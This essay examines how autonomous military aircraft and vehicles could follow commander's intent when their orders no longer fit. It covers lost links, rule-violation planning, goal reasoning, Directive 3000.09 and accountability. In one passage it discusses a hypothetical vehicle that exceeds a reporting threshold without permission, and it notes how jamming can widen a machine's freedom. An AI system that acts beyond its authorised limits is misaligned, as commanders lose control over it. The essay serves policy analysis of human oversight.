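The test questions should come from an officer who didn't encode the order, since an engineer who overlooked a situation when encoding it is unlikely to ask about it. Some questions should also be new each time, or developers may adjust the software until it passes the standard set. When the software's answer differs from the commander's, the order may be at fault. A commander who sees the last aircraft heading for the fords may realise that the fords are the better choice if the bridge is probably down, and that the order should have allowed for this.

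## What should the machine do when its orders no longer fit?

Test questions before launch cover only the situations an officer thought of. When something else happens, the aircraft can rely only on the purpose and limits stated in its orders, often without a radio link. It could fly home, ask for instructions, replan, break a minor rule or even pursue a new goal. The right response depends on which part of the order no longer fits.

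### Three ways an order can fail

| What has failed | Example at the river | What would still be useful |
|---|---|---|
| The goal has become impossible | Fog will cover all three crossings until 06:30, so no report can reach 90% certainty by 06:00 | A best estimate by 06:00, or a firm answer later |
| The limits cannot all be met | Jamming closes the gap between the hospital and artillery airspace, and the way round uses fuel the aircraft must keep in reserve | Getting home while breaking the least important limit |
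| The goal can be met but no longer serves its purpose | The villagers have begun crossing by boat three kilometres downstream | A report on the boats |

Planning software can distinguish an impossible goal from conflicting limits by searching twice. It first looks for a plan that meets the goal and every limit. If it finds none, it drops the goal and looks for any plan that stays within the limits, such as flying home. If it finds one, only the goal was the problem. If it still finds none, the limits conflict with each other.

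A failed search doesn't always prove that no plan exists. The planner may have run out of time, or the fog may lift earlier than forecast.

Neither search can show that a goal has lost its purpose. The software can detect this only if the order includes a condition it can test, such as the "needed while" line suggested for the river order.

The purpose also matters when the goal is impossible. The river order requires 90% confidence, so an aircraft that reaches only 70% for the upstream ford reports nothing. But a commander who had that estimate could send someone to wade across and check, or postpone the evacuation by half an hour. The order should therefore include a fallback goal, such as sending the best estimate available at 06:00.

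### Returning, asking and replanning

Many uncrewed aircraft respond to a lost link with a preset action, usually flying home. On 2 August 2010, a U.S. Navy Fire Scout helicopter lost its link during a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. It should have returned to the airfield, but it flew about 37 kilometres towards Washington and entered restricted airspace before operators regained control. The Navy blamed a software fault.

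A return flight can work as designed and still violate the order. The straight line home from the upstream ford might cross the hospital airspace, so the software has to check the return route against the same limits as any other. Turning back as soon as the link fails also means the aircraft brings home no pictures of the crossings, even though the radio may have been the only problem.

Asking leaves the decision with the commander, but takes time even when the link works. A good question includes the options, the time by which the aircraft needs an answer, and what it will do if none arrives. At 05:30, for example, an aircraft could report that fog covers all three crossings, offer to wait until 06:20 or return, and say it will wait unless told otherwise by 05:40. A commander who wants it to wait can then save time by not replying.

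The machine needs no extra authority to replan within the limits of its orders. If fog hides the bridge, the aircraft goes to a ford instead, and every part of the order stays in force. The software should normally try replanning before it breaks a rule or changes the goal, but replanning can't help when no permitted plan exists.

### Corbett's preloaded key tasks

In an article for the Modern War Institute, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett, who leads a research team at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, proposes loading the key tasks from the commander's intent into each drone before launch. If jamming cut the drone off from its operator, it would return to those tasks.

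In his fictional example, a ground unit is looking for enemy systems that its planners have listed in order of importance. After losing their links, the drones fly to a series of preloaded areas. Software scans the video for anything on the list and estimates its coordinates. The drones navigate without GPS, using motion sensors and a map they build from their surroundings. A drone that finds something flies back towards the place where jamming cut its link, and on towards its operator if necessary. Once the link returns, the drone reports and receives new orders.

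The planner has to count the time needed to fly back and report as part of the task. Suppose a river aircraft loses its link at 04:55, halfway through its fifty-minute flight. It reaches the river at 05:20 and needs 25 minutes to get back to where the link failed. To report by 06:00 it must leave by 05:35, which gives it 15 minutes at the crossings. If the link had failed at 04:45, it would have to leave by 05:25, after 5 minutes there. Both figures assume that the jammed area hasn't grown. If the three aircraft can still exchange data at short range, one could carry all the results back while the others keep searching.

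Corbett chose key tasks because they are the easiest part of the commander's intent to turn into instructions for a machine. But key tasks don't include the purpose behind them, so his drones would visit the preloaded areas even if the enemy had left an hour earlier. The proposal therefore deals well with a lost link but does much less for an order that no longer fits. He acknowledges that no single military system yet combines the necessary abilities. He also points out that a drone that never fires can still help to kill people, because other units may attack the coordinates it sends.

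### Breaking the least important rule

When no plan obeys every limit, software can look for the plan that does the least damage to them. Researchers call this minimum-violation planning. In 2013, Luis Reyes Castro, Pratik Chaudhari and colleagues described a version for self-driving cars, which can sometimes reach their destination only by breaking a rule such as keeping to the correct lane. The method has three parts:

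1. The software samples possible movements at random and joins them into a network of paths.
2. It measures how badly each path breaks each rule, by the amount of time it would have to cut out of the path for the rest to obey the rule. A car that spends four seconds in the wrong lane scores four.
3. It compares the paths in strict order of priority and picks the one with the smallest violation.

Reyes Castro and his colleagues proved that the planner's path approaches the best possible one as the number of samples grows. They tested the planner in simulation and showed that it can run on a real self-driving vehicle on the road, but lanes are much easier to represent than a battlefield.

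Suppose the jamming at the river has closed the gap when an aircraft needs to go home. It has enough fuel for the direct flight plus 15 minutes, and its orders require it to land with 10 minutes' fuel left. Flying round the artillery airspace takes 8 minutes longer.

| Option | Closed airspace | Return to base | Fuel reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly through the gap | Might enter it | Yes | Kept |
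| Fly round the artillery airspace | Stays out | Yes | 3 minutes short |
| Land in a field near the river | Stays out | No | Kept |

If returning to base ranks above keeping the fuel reserve, the planner sends the aircraft the long way round, and it lands with 7 minutes of fuel left. If the detour took 20 minutes, the aircraft would run out of fuel before reaching base, so the planner would choose the field.

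The closed airspace remains a hard constraint. The planner can respect it even when the detour is too long, because the aircraft can land in a field. Before making a set of limits unbreakable, designers should check that the vehicle can obey all of them at once from anywhere on the mission, even if that means sacrificing it. A landing can also injure someone on the ground, so the software needs a list of suitable fields.

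For some rules, duration is a poor measure of how serious a violation is. A second in the path of an artillery shell is worse than a minute at the edge of an area where the guns are silent. Each rule needs its own unit, as in a rulebook. For the fuel reserve, for example, the unit could be the number of minutes by which the reserve falls short.

### Choosing a new goal

If the villagers are already crossing by boat, a better route to the bridge doesn't help them. Goal reasoning lets software replace the goal itself. A well-known example is ARTUE, which Matthew Molineaux, Matthew Klenk and David Aha presented in 2010. It works in a cycle:

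1. It compares what its plan predicted with what its sensors report.
2. If they differ, it looks for an explanation.
3. If the explanation matches a condition in its rules, it creates a new goal.
4. It decides which of its goals to pursue now, and plans for that goal.

On missions with unexpected events in a naval training simulation, ARTUE generally scored higher than reduced versions of the same program, including one that could replan but not change its goals.

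NASA has used a similar idea in orbit. In May 2004, software on the Earth Observing-1 satellite detected heat from Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica, in an image the satellite had just taken. The software then scheduled another observation for a few hours later without waiting for instructions from the ground. This was a real mission, not a simulation, but changing what a satellite observes can't cause a collision.

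The river aircraft's software might begin the cycle by predicting that people will be waiting near the bridge at 05:30. The camera shows an empty road and, further downstream, boats full of people. The software concludes that the evacuation has started by boat and creates a goal of counting the boats and the people still on the bank.

That explanation could be wrong, since the people might be fishermen or soldiers. Sending one aircraft to look at the boats while the other two finish their inspections would limit the harm from a mistake. If the software sent all three and the boats turned out to be irrelevant, the commander would have no answer about any crossing.

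The new goals in these systems also come from people. ARTUE's developers wrote the rules that link situations to goals, and scientists decided in advance which events the satellite should follow up. The software only chooses when to apply a goal. This makes goal reasoning less flexible than its name suggests, but easier to use in a military order, because a commander can read the list of permitted goals and cross some out.

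### Authorising actions in advance

Someone has to take responsibility for such a list, and Devitt (2023) proposes in *Meaningful Human Command* that commanders do so through an "advance control directive", which records what they authorise an autonomous system to do later, when they may be unable to decide in time. She takes the idea from advance care directives, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

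She has three situations in mind. One person may have to supervise many vehicles at once. Some systems, such as missile defences, act too quickly for anyone to follow. Others, such as underwater vehicles on long patrols, act so slowly that nobody can keep paying attention. In all three situations, a commander can think more carefully before the mission than during it.

The preparation matters as much as the directive. Commanders would work with the system in development, simulations, exercises and trials until they knew how it behaved. The simulation would slow down a fast system and speed up a slow one so that people could judge each decision at a comfortable pace. Commanders would then choose the permitted actions after consulting experts. If something went wrong, investigators could compare the vehicle's actions with the directive.

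An entry for the river might authorise an aircraft without a link to stay until 06:20 if fog covers every crossing, even if it then has to land in a field. An engineer could set the same behaviour in the lost-link settings, but with the entry, a commander has considered the loss of an aircraft and accepted it.

Devitt describes herself as a philosopher and cognitive scientist, not a lawyer. She presents a method but doesn't specify what a directive should permit or forbid. She also leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to address legal and ethical concerns.

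Unlike a patient writing an advance care directive, who accepts risks to their own body, a commander may accept risks on behalf of villagers who have no say. Advance care directives also have a mixed record. In 2004, Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider argued that living wills had largely failed, partly because people can't reliably predict what they will want in circumstances they have never experienced. Simulation might help commanders more than patients, since commanders can rehearse the situation many times. Listing the assumptions behind each authorisation would also help. For instance, the permission to wait until 06:20 could lapse if the aircraft detects gunfire near the river.

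### A detour of 7%

Orders can also let a vehicle handle small changes alone and require it to report larger ones. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical casualty-evacuation vehicle that must report delays above 5%. It meets a detour of 7%, loses its communications link and proceeds.

If a vehicle loses its link and continues despite a delay above 5%, whether this is initiative or disobedience depends on what the commander meant by the 5% threshold. If it only triggers a report, the commander wants to know about longer delays but hasn't reserved the decision, so the vehicle may continue and should report as soon as the link returns. But if the commander meant to decide about any delay above 5%, the vehicle has exceeded its authority. An officer could easily write "report delays above 5%" and mean either.

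Proceeding serves the purpose better. On a journey of 40 minutes, 5% is 2 minutes and 7% is 2 minutes 48 seconds. Stopping for even a minute to recover the link would delay the casualty by more than the 48-second difference. A human driver who stopped would probably be reprimanded.

But the commander may have had reasons that the percentage doesn't show. A helicopter may be waiting to meet the vehicle, or the road on the detour may be mined. The vehicle can calculate the delay from its map, but it can't learn from the map why the commander wanted to hear about the delay.

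"Initiative" may also be too generous a word for what the software did. If an engineer programmed the vehicle to carry on whenever it loses its link, it followed that instruction, and the real question is whether the commander knew about the setting and agreed to it. An order could remove the doubt by separating the point at which the vehicle reports from the point at which it needs permission. With invented numbers:

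| Total delay | Link working | Link lost |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | Proceed | Proceed |
| 5% to 15% | Report and proceed | Proceed; report when the link returns |
| Over 15% | Ask before taking the detour | Take the quickest permitted route to any medical post |

Under this table, the vehicle was right to proceed. The percentages have to apply to the whole journey, because otherwise three detours of 4% each would add 12% without triggering a report.

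### Limits that a lost link must not relax

A delay of a few minutes is a matter of degree, and the commander who set the margin can accept a longer one, but a vehicle should keep to limits that are not a matter of degree however long it has been out of contact.

Some constraints protect people who never agreed to the risk, such as patients in a hospital, who gain nothing if the machine takes a shortcut over their roof. Legal prohibitions and rules of engagement belong in the same group, because subordinate commanders can't loosen them even when the machine can reach them by radio.

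Other constraints, such as those on artillery airspace, are controlled by a different headquarters. A lack of radio messages is not evidence that this airspace is safe. A human pilot could sometimes tell by watching the gun line, but a small drone's software probably can't.

If losing the link gives a vehicle more freedom, an enemy with a jammer can give it that freedom. An enemy could ambush the casualty vehicle by blocking the main road, jamming the radio and waiting on the detour. The commander should fix the permissions for a lost link before departure, and those permissions should never allow anything the commander would have refused over the radio. This doesn't prevent the ambush, but it stops an enemy from using jamming to make the vehicle take a forbidden route.

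### What Directive 3000.09 requires of weapons

American policy is stricter about armed systems. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Both must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

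Without a link, the weapon can't obtain that input, so it has to stop. It can't proceed with a small overrun as the casualty vehicle did, and the directive mentions no margin such as 5%. A commander who wants to allow more time or a larger area has to include it in the intended limits from the start.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't apply to the river aircraft or to an unarmed casualty vehicle. It also governs only the engagement. An armed drone that breaks off an attack may still fly on to photograph the bridge, and the directive doesn't specify where it should go next.

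The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* was more explicit about lost links. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications failed, the system would not attack targets that an operator hadn't already selected. The 2023 version drops this sentence, but the effect is limited because under both versions a weapon that switched to choosing its own targets would generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The exceptions include some defences against incoming attacks. The 2023 version is stricter about ending an engagement, because it adds area and other constraints to a rule that previously mentioned only time.

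The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause doesn't cover the general policy that a weapon must stop or ask when it can't stay within its limits.

The 2023 text may not last much longer. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed it as the latest version. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, followed by yearly reviews. But *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul based on The Washington Post, described the Pentagon as still revising the directive after United Nations talks in Geneva in September, so the 2023 version appears to have remained in force.

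Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the speed of the revision. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) noted that the existing procedures keep weapons within a geographic area and allow people to stop their use. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

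## Does mission command apply to machines at all?

A weapon that stops at its limits, as Directive 3000.09 requires, is obedient, but mission command involves more than obedience. The U.S. Army bases it on the seven principles in the table below. In *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, Bunker (2020) argues that the Army meant mission command solely for people commanding people. According to Viher (2020), a Croatian officer who reviewed the paper, Bunker concluded that machines could fully meet only two of the seven principles. Hepworth and colleagues reassessed six of the seven in 2026 and rejected only mutual trust.

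| Principle | Bunker's verdict | Bunker's reason | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | An algorithm can do a job effectively | Not reassessed |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Software can calculate possible outcomes | Yes |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Machines can share logic but not morality | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Works only for mathematically well-defined problems | Yes |
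| Mission orders | Partly | The same | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | The same | Yes, within set bounds |
| Mutual trust | No | Trust is an emotion that grows out of shared experience | No |

Bunker asks whether a machine has the qualities of a human subordinate, and points out that machines feel no love, fear, camaraderie or hate. Hepworth and his co-authors instead ask whether a commander could get the same result from a machine by other means.

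Bunker's reason for three of his "partly" verdicts is weaker now than when he wrote. As Viher reports it, computers had beaten people only in clearly defined settings such as chess, go and poker, and did much worse than people as problems became more complex. Bunker's paper is dated 29 May 2020, one day after OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-3. Language models now handle many tasks that nobody has defined mathematically. But Bunker is still right that an enemy can provoke a fast autonomous system into killing civilians so that their deaths turn a passive population against the force that sent the system. This can happen even if the system chooses its targets well by its own criteria.

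### What replaces trust

Michael, then a U.S. Air Force major at an Army staff school, calls trust the "golden thread" of mission command in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020). By his count, the Army's manual describes five of the seven principles in terms of trust. According to a 2021 article summary in Small Wars Journal, each principle makes the next more effective. If so, a machine that lacks trust might also do worse on the other six.

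Whether mission command applies to machines depends on what trust does in it. Commanders trust subordinates to stay within the intent, and subordinates trust commanders to back them afterwards. A lieutenant who expects blame for a reasonable mistake will wait for orders. Software has no career to protect and doesn't need that reassurance, so its inability to trust a commander may matter less than Bunker's "no" suggests. An uncrewed aircraft does need some way to tell a genuine order from a forged one, but cryptography can provide that.

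The commander still needs grounds for relying on the machine. Michael borrows a distinction from research on small military teams between person-based trust, which grows slowly as people watch how someone behaves, and category-based trust, which is available at once, as when a soldier trusts a medic they have never met because the medic is qualified. Hepworth's group wants something close to category-based trust. They would replace mutual trust with a one-way "functional confidence" that the machine will perform within defined bounds. Training, evaluation and certification establish this confidence before the operation, and the machine's reports let the commander keep checking it afterwards.

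Testing can quantify this confidence. If software completes 3,000 simulated missions without misreading its orders, a tester can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 0.1%. At one second per mission, the test takes 50 minutes, whereas Shattuck's experiment needed weeks of preparation to obtain 32 responses.

But someone has to judge the results. A program can check whether an aircraft entered the hospital airspace, but only the commander can decide whether an unexpected choice of ford served the intent. At a minute each, 3,000 such judgements would take 50 hours. The 0.1% also applies only to missions like those in the test, and an enemy will try to create different ones.

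Michael notes that updates bring a third party into the relationship between commander and machine, because the commander must also rely on the machine's designers. Certifying one version gives little assurance about a later version that the designers have changed. He also argues that a weapon with little human oversight needs much more testing than one working beside a person, though he doesn't say how much more.

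Familiarity with a machine is a worse reason to trust it than good test results. Michael cites a survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider in which troops who direct air strikes rated drones as riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, though those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them. They may have learned how well drones work, or just got used to them. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply robot that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its reward function. The soldiers could easily take this for loyalty and start treating the robot like a dog.

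### Understanding, intent and orders

Of the seven principles of mission command, mission orders apply most clearly to machines. A mission order states a result and leaves out the method, which suits an automated planner because it is built to find methods.

The case for answering "yes" on shared understanding is much weaker. Hepworth and colleagues say that a machine can build a functional model of the mission, its objectives and its constraints, but they also write that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined", because researchers have measured only how well people understand machines. "Functional confidence" doesn't fill this gap, because it describes the commander's attitude rather than anything in the software.

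A commander could at least test a machine for some understanding by changing the purpose of an order and nothing else. The river planner would fail this test because it produces the same plan whether villagers or tanks will cross.

Sceptics can reply that such a test covers only the purposes somebody thought to try. People fill the gaps in an order with implicit intent drawn from their upbringing and shared service, which a machine lacks. Michael similarly expects people to do better than machines with guidance that isn't "easily programmable".

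Language models weaken this objection without removing it. They are trained on vast amounts of human writing, and a good one will list the children and old people among the villagers. But it won't have access to what this commander said at last week's exercise unless someone records it. In software, identifying a fact and acting on it are also separate steps. A pilot who sees children playing below will usually climb without being told to, but a language model may describe the same children accurately while a separate planner, which has no penalty for frightening them, keeps the aircraft low.

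### Initiative and risk

Under Army doctrine, disciplined initiative means following orders until they no longer fit the situation, then acting within the commander's intent. Hepworth and his co-authors accept it for machines in a "functionally bounded" form, in which the machine combines basic actions in ways nobody programmed for that particular event. Their evidence is the fictional casualty evacuation with the 7% detour. The story illustrates what they mean by initiative, but it can't show that a real vehicle would do as well, because its writers decide how the machine behaves and whether the commander approves.

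Bunker and Hepworth's group agree that machines can accept risk, but both seem to confuse accepting a risk with calculating it. Software can estimate a 10% chance of losing an aircraft, but it loses nothing in a crash, even one that kills patients in a hospital ward. Accepting the risk means answering for the decision to take it, which only the commander can do.

Michael comes closer to this view. In his account, a commander's intent and orders express the risk the commander has accepted, and that risk determines how much initiative the machine gets. He also expects that with fewer soldiers in danger, commanders will worry less about their own losses and more about escalation and harm to civilians.

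### Command in place of control

Diplomats and campaigners have mostly asked for something else, "meaningful human control", a term that the British organisation Article 36 brought into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. It has no agreed definition. Hepworth and colleagues list four elements that most versions share:

- Operators have the training and information to make sound decisions.
- Someone can intervene, with enough time to understand what is happening.
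- Testing has shown that the system is predictable and reliable.
- A framework of accountability covers the system from design to retirement.

They want "meaningful human command" instead, in which the commander states the intent and limits and the machine acts alone within them. (Devitt uses the term differently, centring it on advance control directives.) They argue that constant supervision depends on radio links an enemy will attack, and slows decisions that autonomy was supposed to speed up. It also doesn't match how armies assign responsibility, since a colonel answers for a battalion without watching every soldier.

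This argument works well against continuous supervision, but many supporters of human control don't ask for that. Hepworth's team itself says that control need not mean steering the vehicle remotely. Both approaches include training, testing and accountability, so the remaining dispute is whether a person must be able to intervene during the mission.

At the river, requiring that a human always be able to intervene would mean the aircraft had to return whenever jamming cut the link, and the commander would get no report. Dropping the requirement there endangers few people. An armed aircraft that nobody can recall is more dangerous, and armies' existing practice of delegating to people doesn't settle whether it should be allowed. The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which at least allows different requirements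 for the two aircraft.

### Synthesized Command and Control

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the U.S. National Defense University also think that a final human approval comes too late. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in May 2026, they write that software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets by the time a person is asked to approve a strike. The person then chooses from whatever options remain. Having a person approve every earlier step would sacrifice the speed that makes the software attractive, so they propose building the commander's intent into the software from the start, as constraints and weighting functions.

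Their model, SYNTHComm, describes a machine's behaviour as a spectrum, rather like the mix of low and high notes in a sound. A(f) is the machine's activity at frequency f. Low frequencies represent things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part according to priorities, risk and conditions. Applying W to A gives S(f), the behaviour that results. In signal processing, the usual equation for such a filter is

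S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

Annett and Giordano don't say what units A has, how to assign a frequency to a decision such as "inspect the ford first", or how a commander's priorities become values of W. Their definitions are also inconsistent. In the text, S is the resulting behaviour, but in the caption to their diagram they call it "supervisory constraints", which would make it an influence on behaviour. They also use f in the caption for variation in operating conditions. An engineer could not build the system from this description, and Annett and Giordano report no test of it.

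Frequency may also be the wrong way to sort behaviour. A sudden swerve to avoid another aircraft and a ten-second dip into the hospital airspace are both fast, so a filter that suppressed one would suppress the other. The separate constraints could close the airspace, but then they, rather than the formula, would be keeping the aircraft out.

The more useful part of Annett and Giordano's proposal extends responsibility beyond individual decisions to the design and settings that produce them. Whoever sets the weights would then share responsibility for what the aircraft does based on them.

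### Who answers for a mistake

A commander can discipline an officer who ignores the intent, and that prospect affects how officers behave, but punishing a machine achieves nothing. Human Rights Watch renewed the wider objection in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), arguing that autonomous weapons would leave gaps in accountability because it is hard to hold people liable for attacks they could not foresee.

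Hepworth and colleagues rightly reply that people always decide to deploy a system, so a chain of responsibility always exists. But the chain may contain nobody who did anything clearly wrong. Suppose an engineer chose a reasonable default size for a closed area, a staff officer left it unchanged, and the commander approved a preview that looked fine. If an aircraft then disturbs a clinic just outside that area, each can blame the other two. Armies have the same problem with human staffs, but the pilot of a crewed aircraft also has a chance to notice the clinic. Naming one officer in advance to answer for the settings would help, if that officer had the time and knowledge to check them.

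### One misreading across a fleet

People misread orders in different ways. Copies of the same program, given the same order and similar data, will tend to misread it in the same way. Suppose each of the three river aircraft has a 10% chance of misreading its order:

| | Separate human crews, independent errors | Identical software, identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average number misreading | 0.3 | 0.3 |
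| Chance that all three misread | 0.1% | 10% |
| Chance that they disagree | 27% | 0% |

The average is the same, but the software is a hundred times more likely to leave the commander with no useful aircraft. Its mistakes are also harder to notice. If two crews head for the fords and the third circles the bridge, the commander will ask why, but three aircraft making the same mistake look well coordinated. The danger grows if, as Hepworth's group envisages, one machine divides up a mission and delegates the parts to others, because they will all act on its misreading. An enemy who discovers the error can also exploit it against every vehicle until somebody fixes it.

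Driverless cars provide a civilian example. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision as a side impact, so the car followed a rule that is sensible after most minor collisions and pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about six metres. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars because any of them might have done the same.

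The recall also shows the advantage of identical software. One update can correct the whole fleet, which an army can't do with a thousand lieutenants. But vehicles cut off by jamming won't receive the update, and a bad update can spread a new error just as quickly.

Using software from several suppliers should help, though less than the table suggests. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. In a million tests, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, probably because some cases are hard for every programmer. Human errors aren't fully independent either, since officers who learned the same doctrine can share a misunderstanding, as in Murphy's experiment.

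### The standard set by people

Any comparison should use mission command as armies practise it. Shattuck's battalion commanders accepted only about half of their own officers' responses. The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) argues that the Army has no formal process for dealing with institutional pressures on trust, and that the result is "uneven and unintended execution during operations". A machine can therefore be useful without matching an ideal lieutenant, but the poor human record isn't evidence that machines do well, and nobody seems to have tested both on the same unexpected events. In 2020, Bunker recommended simulations, exercises and war games with mixed teams. The 2026 proposals still offer only a story and a formula, and neither appears to have drawn a detailed published rebuttal.

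Some sceptics worry more about the people in the chain of command than about the machines. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* warns that new technology may lead senior leaders to bypass their staffs and junior commanders, moving decisions up to the political or strategic level and ending mission command. *From Tools to Teammates*, a study for the Australian Army, is more hopeful and sees the existing culture of mission command as opening the way to working with autonomous systems.

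Goal-level tasking could lead to either result. When each drone needed a pilot, a general who wanted to look at a ford had to go through the unit that flew it. If software can act on a sentence from anyone, the general's staff can task the three aircraft directly, and the captain waiting at the river with the villagers may find that the aircraft have been sent elsewhere. An army could prevent this by giving the captain authority over the aircraft until 06:00, but it would have to make that rule deliberately, because the software itself would let either officer task them.
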